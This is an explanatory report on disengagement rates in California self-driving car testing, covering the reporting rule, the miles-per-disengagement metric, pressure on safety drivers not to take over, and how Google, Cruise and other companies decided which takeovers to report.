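# Disengagement rates in self-driving car testing and the pressure on safety drivers not to take over

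## Safety drivers, disengagements and the incentive in question

Companies developing self-driving cars test prototypes on public roads with a trained safety driver behind the wheel. In autonomous mode, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, and the safety driver takes control when it fails or looks about to. A disengagement is the end of autonomous mode, either because the system detects a fault or because the driver takes over. For more than a decade, California required companies to report their disengagements every year, and the miles a car covered between them became the best-known public measure of progress in the field. Critics charge that this measure rewards companies whose safety drivers hold back from taking over. California replaced the requirement in 2026, but any company that counts takeovers can still put pressure on its drivers not to intervene. Safety drivers are often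 the last protection other road users have. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel.

### The person in the seat

Software that does well in simulation and on recorded data still fails on the road. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Technical University of Munich test in which a Volkswagen van drove 236 km in ordinary traffic on open-source driving software. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without a disengagement. That 98.7% success rate would be good enough for many uses of machine learning, but at three of the other four lights the software mistook a red light for a green one or for a signal that was off, and somebody had to be there to stop the van. Companies also test on the road to find problems they have not thought of. Urmson (2018), then chief executive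 of the self-driving company Aurora, wrote in *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress* that simulated miles are valuable but the right road miles bring situations that nobody anticipated.

California's rules set out three stages for autonomous vehicles, starting with a safety driver, then testing with nobody at the wheel, then full deployment. Most manufacturers must cover at least 50,000 autonomous miles with a driver before they may test without one, according to the law firm Sidley's guide, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June 2025, 30 operators had permission to test with a safety driver and 6 had permission to test without one, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*. A car can move from the first stage to the second within months. In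 April 2026, The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reported that the Lucid robotaxis Uber and the software company Nuro were testing in San Francisco still had a human operator at the wheel as backup. By late November, Nuro had begun tests with the seat empty, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

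Philip Koopman (2020) explains from a safety engineer's standpoint, in *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)*, why the safety driver's job is harder than it looks. Safety drivers must know what is going on around the car and what the car should do next. They must notice when something starts to go wrong, whether because of another motorist or a software defect, and act at the right moment without making matters worse. They do this under some pressure to keep the car gathering data, and for most of a shift nothing happens. Koopman concludes that assessments of a test car's safety should focus mainly on the human, because the public's safety depends on how well that person supervises an unfinished machine.

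### What goes into the number

A takeover, which some companies call an intervention, is any moment when the safety driver assumes control from the software. Some disengagements involve no decision by the driver, because the system detects its own fault. Companies also left some takeovers out of their reports, because California's former rule covered only those required for safe operation, and companies interpreted that condition differently. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, that drivers started about 86% of the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023.

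The measure that made headlines is a simple ratio:

$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{\text{miles driven in autonomous mode}}{\text{number of disengagements counted}}$$

The Munich van had 30 disengagements in 236 km, or about one every 4.9 miles. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced a rise from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019). The Munich software was surely much worse, but the two figures don't show how much worse, because the roads, the drivers and the rules for counting all differed.

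A little algebra shows why. Suppose a car runs into $s$ doubtful situations per mile, meaning moments when an attentive person might wonder whether the software will cope, and suppose the driver takes over in a fraction $p$ of them. Leave aside the disengagements that the system starts itself. Then

$$\text{miles per disengagement} = \frac{1}{s \times p}$$

Better software and easier roads lower $s$. The driver's readiness to act is $p$. Halving either $s$ or $p$ doubles the published figure, so an outsider who sees only that figure cannot tell which one changed.

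The choice of roads alone can greatly change a disengagement rate. The trucking start-up Starsky Robotics pointed out in HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point* that a truck can drive more than 1,100 miles from Houston to Phoenix on one interstate highway. Those miles are far easier than 1,100 miles of New York streets. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, described how a company could get a good ranking by driving plenty of easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing somewhere else, as reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*.

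The driver's effect on the disengagement rate is harder to see from outside, but the researchers in the Munich study looked for it in their recordings. An expert annotator judged that in 6 of the 30 disengagements the van had been driving safely and legally, and the driver had stepped in from discomfort or caution. Excluding those six raises the average from 4.9 to 6.1 miles per disengagement, with no change to the software. In five of the six, the van was approaching an object that it had detected, and Seegert and colleagues suggest that the driver doubted whether it had. That doubt was reasonable, because in eight other disengagements the software had lost track of something that was still there, in one case a bus directly ahead. The annotator sorted needless takeovers from necessary ones afterwards, using the logs but not the driver's own account. Nobody in the driver's seat could have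 sorted them that way at the time, so a driver who tries to make fewer precautionary takeovers will also miss some necessary ones.

Drivers' readiness to take over can also change without anyone intending it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that disengagement rates may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system itself stays the same.

### How waiting pays

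The incentive begins with how people read disengagement rates. After California released a batch of disengagement reports in early 2018, leading news outlets announced that self-driving cars "need humans less and less". RealClearPolicy's *Put Driverless Cars Back in the Slow Lane* (2018) criticized that reading. Executives treated the reports as a ranking. Kyle Vogt, chief executive of General Motors' self-driving division Cruise, had predicted that Cruise would take "the number one spot", according to Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018). Investors also saw the figures, and most had little else to judge by because the companies kept their engineering data private.

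If a company in such a contest tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, $p$ goes up and its figure goes down, while a rival with identical software and drivers who wait longer looks more advanced. Koopman argued in 2020 that the measure penalizes companies for asking drivers to take over quickly, and so gives them a reason to allow the car more slack. Even without intending harm, managers and drivers under competitive pressure can persuade themselves, one borderline case at a time, that it was probably safe to let the car carry on. Koopman imagined a driver, under instructions to keep the numbers looking good, who lets a test car run a red light late at night with no one around.

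In an invented example, drivers A and B test identical software for 10,000 miles each, and each car meets 100 doubtful situations. Eighty are mild, with a 0.1% chance of a crash if the driver doesn't take over, and 20 are risky, with a 5% chance. Driver A takes over in all 100. If a takeover always prevents a crash, A's car records 100 miles per disengagement and its expected number of crashes is zero. Driver B takes over in only 18 of the risky situations, so B's car records 10,000 ÷ 18, or about 556, miles per disengagement, which makes the software look more than five times as good. But the expected number of crashes for B's car is 0.18, with 80 × 0.001 from the mild situations and 2 × 0.05 from the two risky ones B missed.

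B is not reckless, since almost all the takeovers that B skips would have been needless and B catches nine risky situations in ten. B's company probably won't see anything wrong either, because the chance of getting through the 10,000 miles without a crash is about 83% if the situations are independent of one another. The company sees a better disengagement rate immediately and every year, and it usually sees no crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues (2021) point out more generally that drivers' preferences can push miles per disengagement and miles per collision in opposite directions, and they propose reading the two together. That would eventually expose B, but at 0.18 expected crashes per 10,000 miles, B's car would cover some 55,000 miles per crash on average, so a small test fleet could go a long time before its miles per collision meant much.

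Companies also have reason to want drivers to take over, since a serious crash can damage them far more than a poor place in a table of disengagement rates. Many did ask for caution. Khan and colleagues report that in many of the 2022 and 2023 cases, drivers disengaged as a precaution because they had been told to do so if they had any doubt. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars and a persistent critic of the reports, argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that they pushed companies towards unsafe conduct. He later judged, though, in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, that the safety driver system was working very well and that accidents in California were extremely rare. The way the rate is calculated means that a company can gain when its drivers wait, but that doesn't show whether they did.

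Starsky Robotics published an unflattering example of this pressure from its own testing on HackerNoon. Early in its development, the company displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a large status board, and managers made it clear that the number mattered to investors. The number improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer went out with the truck and found that it still had faults. The safety driver had not been taking over when they occurred unless the truck threatened other traffic, believing that this helped the company. The account gives no dates or figures and seems to concern a single driver, so it cannot show how common the behavior was. It does show that a prominently displayed metric and a remark about investors can discourage a driver from taking over, even if nobody orders it.

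### Holding back and not looking

The Starsky driver was watching the truck, saw it misbehave and chose to wait. Drivers can also fail to take over because they are looking elsewhere or thinking about something else. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people monitor an automated system poorly, typically because it rarely fails. Neither kind of missed takeover is counted as a disengagement, so both raise the reported miles per disengagement.

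They are not equally dangerous, as a third invented driver shows. Driver C takes over in every doubtful situation C notices, but watches the road only 18% of the time. This unrealistically low share was chosen so that C averages the same 18 takeovers as B and the same 556 miles per disengagement. B's takeovers were all in risky situations, but C takes over in any doubtful situation C happens to see, so on average C catches fewer than four of the twenty risky ones. C's expected number of crashes is about 0.89, nearly five times B's.

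Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why safety drivers probably become worse at both spotting danger and responding to it as the software improves. A driver who rarely sees a failure loses track of the situation and becomes less able to spot danger. The driver also comes to trust the car, and so is slower to believe that a danger needs a human response. This trust makes it harder to tell why a driver who sees a hazard waits, because the driver may be responding to a manager's target or may simply expect the car to brake. For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues regard the disengagement rate as a misleading indicator of safety, and add that using it as one creates an incentive to improve the rate instead of safety.

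The remedies also differ. A company can relieve the pressure on a driver who holds back by dropping the target and making clear that it won't penalize needless takeovers. That doesn't help a driver who has stopped watching. For those drivers, Koopman recommends measuring attention throughout the shift and perhaps cutting shifts from two hours to as little as 30 minutes. Koopman also wants companies to count near misses and broken traffic rules, because the danger in testing comes from disengagements that should have happened but didn't. A camera pointed at the driver can show whether they were looking at the road. Finding out why a driver who was looking didn't take over requires other evidence, such as what managers asked for and rewarded, and the driver's own account.

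## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2025

Most public figures on takeovers came from California, whose legislature passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first testing rules in 2014. Companies then filed eleven rounds of annual disengagement reports, the last covering the year to November 2025. The reports recorded only takeovers that happened, and the definition was loose enough that two companies could treat the same event differently.

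### The rule

The DMV's original order, reprinted in full in Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014), defines a disengagement as the end of autonomous mode either because a failure of the technology is detected or because the test driver has to switch the system off and take control immediately to keep the car operating safely. Under this definition, taking over to let another motorist merge, or to return to the garage after a shift, did not count as a disengagement.

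The order did not specify who had to detect a failure. If a driver noticed the car drifting towards the curb and corrected it early, one company could report that as a detected failure, while another could conclude that safe operation had not yet required anyone to step in.

Each company with a testing permit had to file a report by January 1 covering the twelve months to November 30. For each month, it had to give the number of disengagements, the kinds of road, and the circumstances, such as weather, roadworks or a collision, and identify any that were planned tests. It also had to report each vehicle's autonomous miles and the time between the system's warning and the driver taking control.

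By September 2024, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations no longer required companies to report how long drivers took to take control, the only item in the report that had bearing on whether they were paying attention. The amended rule also covered driverless cars, and companies now had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started each disengagement. They also had to describe the causes in language that a non-technical person could understand.

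Neither version covered takeovers that should have happened but didn't. The 2014 order required test drivers to monitor the car actively whenever they weren't driving it. But if a driver missed a hazard, or saw one and didn't take over, the company had nothing to report unless the car hit something, in which case it had to file a separate accident report within ten days.

Much of the industry's driving also fell outside the rule. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), companies did not have to report testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or report on systems below Level 3 on the 0-to-5 scale of the engineering body SAE International. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving itself, at least in the conditions it was designed for. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was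 therefore exempt. Services running under a deployment permit were also exempt, so a company's miles dropped out of the reports when it moved from testing to commercial service.

Some companies did most of their test driving outside California. TechNode (2020) reported that WeRide, a robotaxi developer from Guangzhou, drove 5,917 miles in California in 2019, with a disengagement every 152 miles. Its fleet in China had covered about 683,000 miles. Waymo drove 352,545 miles in California in 2017, less than a fifth of the nearly two million it claimed nationwide that year, according to Bigelow (2018), in *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*.

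### What counted was up to the company

Khan and colleagues found that each tester had its own definition of a reportable takeover. Waymo, for instance, simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and left out the cases that would have been harmless. Bigelow noted that one company might report an event while another did not report a nearly identical one.

In 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, Templeton distinguished four kinds of disengagement. In a true safety intervention, the driver prevents a collision or a breach of the law. In a precautionary takeover, the driver fears a problem, but simulation later shows that the car would have handled the situation. In the other two kinds, the software detects a fault and requests a takeover, or the car hesitates and the driver steps in to avoid holding up traffic. The rule plainly covered true safety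 interventions and detected faults, and it arguably left out hesitation. Precautionary takeovers were harder to classify, because a takeover can seem necessary for safe operation at the time and later prove unnecessary. In its reasons for the 2026 rules that replaced the reports, the California DMV described the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the rule's text.

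Drivers exercised judgment before the company did. An analyst at the consultancy Guidehouse Insights told the Detroit News that every company had its own procedures for taking control and some were more conservative than others. A low figure might mean only that the person in the seat was less willing to take chances. So two human decisions, one in the car and one in the office, lay between the software and the published number. If the company reports only a fraction $r$ of its drivers' takeovers, the earlier formula becomes

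$$\text{miles per reported disengagement} = \frac{1}{s \times p \times r}$$

A company that reports only one in three takeovers triples its reported miles per disengagement. It gets the same increase if its drivers take over a third as often, but only the second affects what happens on the road. A company that can leave harmless takeovers out of its report has less reason to discourage drivers from making them.

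The DMV supplied no standard categories for causes, so companies wrote their own descriptions. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article by a lawyer, criticizes the most common phrase, "perception discrepancy", because it could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction. The parts maker Valeo called a similar error a "false detection of object". Toyota Research Institute described almost all of its disengagements as proactive actions by the safety driver, which does not explain why the driver acted.

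Companies also had little reason to fear a check on their figures. All the data were self-reported, with little accountability (9to5Mac, 2021). The DMV did penalize some companies, but for sending no report rather than an inaccurate one. It revoked two companies' permits (California DMV, 2020) and later suspended another's (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*, 2024).

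### From filings to a league table

Comparisons between companies began with the first reports, from which Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) calculated in *Autonomous Vehicles* that Google had about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz about 980. Google drove 92% of all the miles in those reports, so there was very little data on most companies.

Mileage then grew unevenly. It fell in 2017, when Waymo cut its California testing by 55% while expanding in Phoenix. In 2018 it quadrupled to 2.05 million miles (California DMV, 2019). CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021), dot.la and Self Drive News' *California Autonomous Vehicle Testing Reaches New Milestone* give the totals for the 2020, 2021 and 2022 reports. In the 2023 reports, nearly 3.3 million of the 9.07 million miles had nobody at the wheel. The total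 then halved, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and recovered in the last round of reports.

| Reports for the year to November 30 | Autonomous test miles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from September 2014) | 460,097 | Dixit and colleagues |
| 2016 | 656,503 | Bigelow |
| 2017 | 507,126 | Bigelow |
| 2018 | about 2.05 million | California DMV |
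| 2019 | about 2.88 million | California DMV |
| 2020 | nearly 2 million | CollisionWeek |
| 2021 | 4.1 million | dot.la |
| 2022 | 5.7 million | Self Drive News |
| 2023 | 9,068,861 | California DMV |
| 2024 | 4,498,066 | California DMV |
| 2025 | more than 9 million | California DMV |

The press paid more attention to the rates. In the 2017 reports, Waymo had the lowest rate, with 63 disengagements, or one every 5,596 miles. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz had the highest rates, with 598 disengagements in 1,454 miles and 842 in 1,088. Yet at about the same time, the consultancy Navigant ranked Bosch and Mercedes's parent, Daimler, third among developers of automated driving. Bosch told Bigelow that its three California cars were there to seek out rare and difficult situations, not to complete an endurance run.

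Cruise's 2017 figures are the hardest to reconcile with using the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. In the last three months of the reporting period, Cruise reported one disengagement every 5,224 miles, close to Waymo's average for the year. But Cruise's cars were in 21 of the 27 crashes that companies reported in California over the whole period. That was one crash every 6,270 miles, compared with one every 88,136 for Waymo. In both September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. Drivers could not have prevented all of these crashes by taking over, since other motorists often run into the back of test cars. Cruise also pointed out that it tested almost entirely in San Francisco, where traffic is dense. Even so, comparing only the autumn disengagement rates would have made the two companies look nearly level.

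The ranking produced its strangest result in the reports for 2019. The Chinese search company Baidu, with four cars, came first.

| Company, 2019 reports | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 10,685 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 6,476 |
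| Nuro | 68,762 | 34 | 2,022 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 142 | 95 |
| Lyft | 42,930 | 1,666 | 26 |

These figures come from The Verge and TechNode, except Waymo's count, which is calculated from its mileage and rate. A year earlier, Baidu had reported 4.86 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 206 miles. It attributed the improvement to rapidly expanding its testing over three years.

Baidu's six disengagements are too few to support a ranking. Three more in the year would have dropped it to third, behind Waymo and Cruise. If Baidu's cars had been exactly as prone to disengagement as Waymo's, they would have had about eight in 108,300 miles on average. Chance alone would then have produced six or fewer about 29% of the time, assuming disengagements occur independently at a constant rate. This calculation favors the ranking because it also assumes that the two companies drove similar roads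 and counted the same events. In an extreme case, Tesla's report for 2019 consisted of one 12.2-mile demonstration run without a disengagement, so the ratio of miles to disengagements has no finite value.

Waymo's view of the reports changed when its ranking did. In early 2019, Waymo (2019) published a chart of its falling disengagement rate and explained that the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. When the 2019 reports put Baidu ahead, Waymo said the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to Claims Journal (2020). But self-interest doesn't explain every complaint. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose 134% in 2019, yet Vogt, who had once predicted that Cruise would take the top spot, called it a myth that disengagements give a meaningful signal of commercial readiness. Baidu, which ranked first, told TechNode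 that comparison between companies was "not that meaningful".

Trade journalists kept ranking companies by their disengagement figures. The Robot Report named Baidu the leader but conceded that safety drivers' decisions were subjective. It suggested following each company's own progress instead, then admitted that outsiders would not know whether a company had become more or less cautious. Some academic work still makes such comparisons too. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the California data one of the most reliable public long-term sources on the subject and tabulates miles per disengagement with a column for year-on-year improvement, though a change in a company's caution could also affect that figure.

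### What researchers could infer

California's disengagement reports were hard to analyze because they came as PDF files and scans, some of them handwritten. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021) spent more than three months turning the reports for 2014 to 2019, along with the crash reports, into spreadsheets for *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*. Two of them extracted the data independently and disagreed on less than 2% of entries. The data still had gaps because some companies had not supplied records of individual disengagements. The researchers recommended that future reports give details of the testing area, because unfamiliar roads can raise the disengagement rate.

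Dixit and colleagues had only the first round of reports, but it included reaction times. In 652 system failures at Google and Mercedes-Benz, drivers took control about 0.83 seconds after the warning on average. Reaction times grew slightly longer as each company's total mileage rose, with correlations of 0.16 at Google and 0.12 at Mercedes-Benz. Dixit and colleagues attribute this to drivers' growing trust in the system, which would fit automation complacency. But the correlations account for less than 3% of the variation, and a change of drivers or routes during those fifteen months could have produced them. Reaction times were also recorded only when the system raised an alert, so the data leave out drivers who had to spot a danger themselves.

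The same study found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73. Dixit and colleagues take this as another sign that trust affects when drivers take over, reasoning that a driver who has seen the system disengage is quicker to do so. Difficult roads would produce the same pattern, because both the software and the driver are more likely to disengage the system there.

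Later researchers had far more events but often less information about each. One study, which Khan and colleagues summarize, began with 159,840 disengagements over 3.67 million miles in the reports from 2014 to 2018. Two testers accounted for about 147,000 of them and had described every human-initiated case as an "operator takeover", so the researchers excluded those. After further exclusions, 5,731 remained, under 4% of the total. Human drivers had initiated 75% of these.

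Khan and colleagues' own study covers 14,778 disengagements from the 2022 and 2023 reports. Humans started 89% of them in 2022 and 84% in 2023. The average of about 86% depends heavily on how Apple's drivers behaved and how Apple counted, because Apple reported about 73% of the disengagements for 2022 and 49% for 2023, or some 62% of the two years together. Only 542 of the descriptions in the reports, about 4%, are distinct, because testers repeated stock phrases. Bosch, which joined the data in 2023, wrote 137 of that year's 304 distinct descriptions.

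Khan and colleagues used those descriptions to work out which part of the software had fallen short. Wrong predictions of what other road users would do were the most common failure, at 24%, followed by planning errors at 21%. Planning errors led in 2022 and prediction errors in 2023, partly because some testers had left and others had joined, and partly because those who remained described events differently. Khan and colleagues say that their categories mostly describe what the system failed to do, not the root cause. Because the descriptions were thin, another team they discuss supplemented the 2021 reports with more than ten hours of public road-test videos. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a machine-learning analysis, repeats the complaint that the reports are very repetitive and often too sparse to reconstruct what happened.

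None of this shows whether drivers held back. One study cited by Sinha and colleagues found that with each additional month of testing, the probability that the system rather than the driver had started a disengagement rose by 0.014. Drivers growing reluctant to take over could explain this trend, but so could drivers paying less attention, software getting better at catching its own faults, or companies reporting fewer of their drivers' takeovers. There is some evidence against reluctance in the instructions drivers received. Dixit and colleagues describe test drivers as under direction to take control as often as they felt necessary, and Khan and colleagues found similar instructions behind many of the later takeovers. But official instructions are weak evidence about informal pressure, and only drivers who followed them would appear in the reports.

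Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a regulator can collect records that are accurate enough for monitoring but cannot support a comparison between companies. For a fair comparison, the recorded event would have to represent the ability being compared, the cars would have to face similar opportunities to fail in similar conditions, and the companies would have to record events in the same way. California's reports guaranteed none of these, so more data of the same kind would not have made the comparison fair. Lin and colleagues add that because severe crashes are rare, it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a statistical difference in safety. All eleven rounds of reports together cover about 41 million.

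### The dispute over the reports

Smith told The Verge in February 2020 that comparing companies' rates was "worse than meaningless" because it created "perverse incentives". His examples were about where companies drive and whether they drive at all. He said a company could register in California, never test there and still look good to investors. He wanted companies to publish detailed summaries of their testing, with context, which none had done. Sam Abuelsamid, then an analyst at Navigant, told The Verge that the reports were "effectively meaningless" and argued for a standard performance test before any company got a permit.

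Koopman and Templeton argued that the reports could make testing more dangerous. In Safe Autonomy (2020), Koopman pointed out that a company's disengagement rate could worsen for good reasons, such as starting to drive in rain or training its drivers to be more careful. He asked California to stop requiring the reports and to encourage measures of how safely companies tested. Templeton likewise held that the public interest was in the safety of the testing, not the quality of the prototypes. He admitted that it was hard to find a measure without perverse incentives, since companies "always develop to the test", and preferred to make robot crashes cost two or three times as much as those of negligent human drivers. Such a rule would penalize a company whose drivers waited too long to take over, but only after a crash.

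Companies and their lawyers objected mainly that the numbers hurt the companies. Aurora, which had 142 disengagements in 13,429 miles in 2019, called the metric "misguided" and attributed a quarter of the disengagements to a single software issue that it had since fixed. The Fenwick article argued that the reports discouraged useful tests, because a company that tried something hard would disengage more often and look less ready than its competitors, and that the emphasis on road miles undervalued simulation. Both points are plausible, but the companies could have supplied the missing context themselves, as the article urged them to do.

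John Simpson, privacy and technology director of the California nonprofit Consumer Watchdog, defended the reports, telling Bigelow that without California's rules nobody outside the companies would know what happened when they used public roads as "their private laboratories". Consumer Watchdog made the same argument about the 2018 reports, noting that Arizona, Washington, Michigan and Pennsylvania did not require them. It asked for more disclosure, including video and technical data after any crash.

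Simpson also used the reports to argue that the technology was not ready, citing the 2,304 disengagements in 507,126 miles in 2017, or one every 220 miles. That average is as unreliable as the rankings, because Bosch and Mercedes-Benz supplied more than 60% of the disengagements from half a percent of the miles. Without them, the figure is one every 584 miles. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on such averages, because residents can still learn from the reports that a company is testing nearby, how much it drives and what it admits has gone wrong. Smith's objection to ranking companies doesn't apply to that information.

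The DMV warned in its 2019, 2020 and 2024 announcements that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology. Its last announcement, in February 2026, described them as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". A spokesman, Martin Greenstein, told The Verge that permit holders had different goals and tested in different ways and places. But the department published each company's miles and disengagements together, so readers could calculate and compare the companies' disengagement rates. From the 2019 reports onwards it offered the data as a spreadsheet file, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021).

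Some public bodies wanted to give the rate more weight. In its *Initial Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the DMV to set basic safety standards, and asked what rates of collisions, disengagements or traffic violations would amount to an unreasonable risk. It also wanted the DMV to publish all the reports, break down mileage by city and county, and require companies to state the category of each disengagement. The breakdown by place would have made the figures easier to interpret, because readers could at least have separated San Francisco's streets from suburban ones. A maximum disengagement rate would have been riskier, because a company that exceeded it could have lost its permit, and every precautionary takeover would have brought the company closer to the limit. Until then, a poor figure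 had damaged a company's prestige and perhaps its ability to attract investment.

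## How Google, Cruise and Apple decided which takeovers counted

A company could have cautious drivers and still keep its disengagement rate low by letting them take over whenever they liked and deciding afterwards which takeovers to report. Google, Cruise and Apple all did some version of this. This practice is the main argument against the claim that disengagement rates discourage takeovers, because a harmless takeover need not count against the company.

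### Google's replays

Google filed its first report in December 2015. Over fifteen months, its cars had driven 424,331 autonomous miles in California with 341 reported disengagements. In 272 of them the car had detected a fault and handed control to the driver, and in the other 69 a driver had felt compelled to intervene, as Consumer Watchdog noted at the time. The report left out most disengagements. The cars went in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, and Waymo (2016), reporting after the Google project had become a separate company, put the yearly total in the "many thousands". Waymo justified the omissions by quoting the DMV's explanation that it had worded its definition so that companies would not report every routine disengagement.

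Google told its drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, whether for safety, for a smoother ride or because another road user was behaving erratically, and to do so if they had any doubt. Each time, the car's system saved a record of the preceding moments and flagged it for review, and the driver added comments. Engineers could replay the event in a simulator, which predicted what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over and where the other cars, cyclists and pedestrians would have gone. The simulator could also run thousands of variations in which everyone moved at slightly different times, speeds or angles.

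Google used simulation results to judge which takeovers had safety significance. It reported these along with the faults the car had detected itself. In simulation, the car would have touched something in 13 of the 69 driver takeovers it reported, so the report also included takeovers that had probably not prevented a collision. Google did not publish how bad the simulated results had to be for an event to count.

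The best-known result from that first report is a rise from 785 miles per disengagement in the last quarter of 2014 to 5,318 in the last quarter of 2015. These figures count only the times the car detected a fault and handed over control. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015* described the change as cars handing over control seven times less often. The average over all fifteen months, including the 69 driver takeovers, is 1,244 miles per disengagement.

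The same split appears a year later. Waymo's reported disengagements fell by 75%, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. Hand-overs by the car fell by 89%, but safety takeovers by drivers fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. So about 95% of the improvement came from faults that the software detected, where the driver's willingness to step in hardly matters. If Google's drivers had come under pressure to hold back, their own takeovers should have fallen more sharply. This is weak evidence against such pressure, because the 19% covers only the takeovers that the company chose to count.

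Google wrote that its objective in testing was "not to minimize disengagements" but to gather as much data as possible while operating safely, and Waymo repeated the statement in 2016. Both still welcomed a drop in disengagements. Chris Urmson, who led the Google project before moving to Aurora, told USA Today that the decline was encouraging, and Waymo (2017) presented its next report as one indication of progress. A company can want software that needs fewer takeovers and still ask its drivers to take over as often as they like, but the drivers have to believe that nobody will hold a takeover against them.

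*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes the method much more fully, using 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019. The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover and feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running that day. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car would have occupied the same space as another road user, assuming at first that everyone else moved as they did in reality.

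An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a crash. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going. The motorist behind never had to brake, so the replay shows that motorist running into the slower, simulated car. So when paths overlap, Waymo replaces the other person's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve in an emergency, and checks again.

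More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no contact in simulation. The other 27 led to contact with another road user, though none of the impacts looked likely to cause severe injury. These figures imply that Waymo's drivers ended autonomous mode more than 27,000 times that year in Phoenix, or at least once every 226 miles. In California, Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,219 miles for roughly the same year. The roads differed, but most of that gap must come from which disengagements Waymo counted. Many of the 27,000 were no doubt routine, such as those at the end of a trip, so we can't tell from the total how readily drivers took over when they were unsure.

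### Cruise's narrow reading and Vogt's essay

Cruise kept its count down by reading the rule narrowly. In November 2017, someone on Twitter claimed to have seen one of its cars run a red light in San Francisco. Cruise explained that the light had turned red while the car was on the crosswalk, and that the safety driver had taken over and driven through the intersection to avoid blocking it. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* reported that this takeover was missing from Cruise's annual report. Cruise replied that California wanted only disengagements for immediate safety and those in which the system had failed, and that this was neither. That is debatable, since a car that needs a person to get it clear of a crosswalk may not have been driving safely.

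The effect on the count may have been large. For November 2016, Cruise reported six "qualifying disengagements" in nearly 2,300 miles in San Francisco, or about one every 380 miles, and declined to explain what made a disengagement qualify. A person involved in the testing said that a car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, over several dozen miles, which is roughly one every ten miles. That rate is nearly 40 times the one Cruise reported, though the source was anonymous and may have used "safety-related" loosely.

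Cruise also read "failure" narrowly. It reported 105 disengagements for 2017 and attributed none of them to a failure of the technology. The DMV then asked eight companies to clarify their reports. *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings* (Edelstein, 2018) lists incidents from Cruise's response, in which its cars planned a turn into a lane without enough room, failed to yield to another vehicle and braked too gently for a stop sign. Most people would call those failures, but Cruise apparently used the word only for breakdowns that the system itself detected.

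In January 2020, a month before California released the 2019 reports, Kyle Vogt, by then Cruise's chief technology officer, published an essay attacking the measure. Claims Journal quoted him calling the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV". According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation. He compared the cautious takeovers to a back-seat passenger's urge to grab the wheel when something alarming happens.

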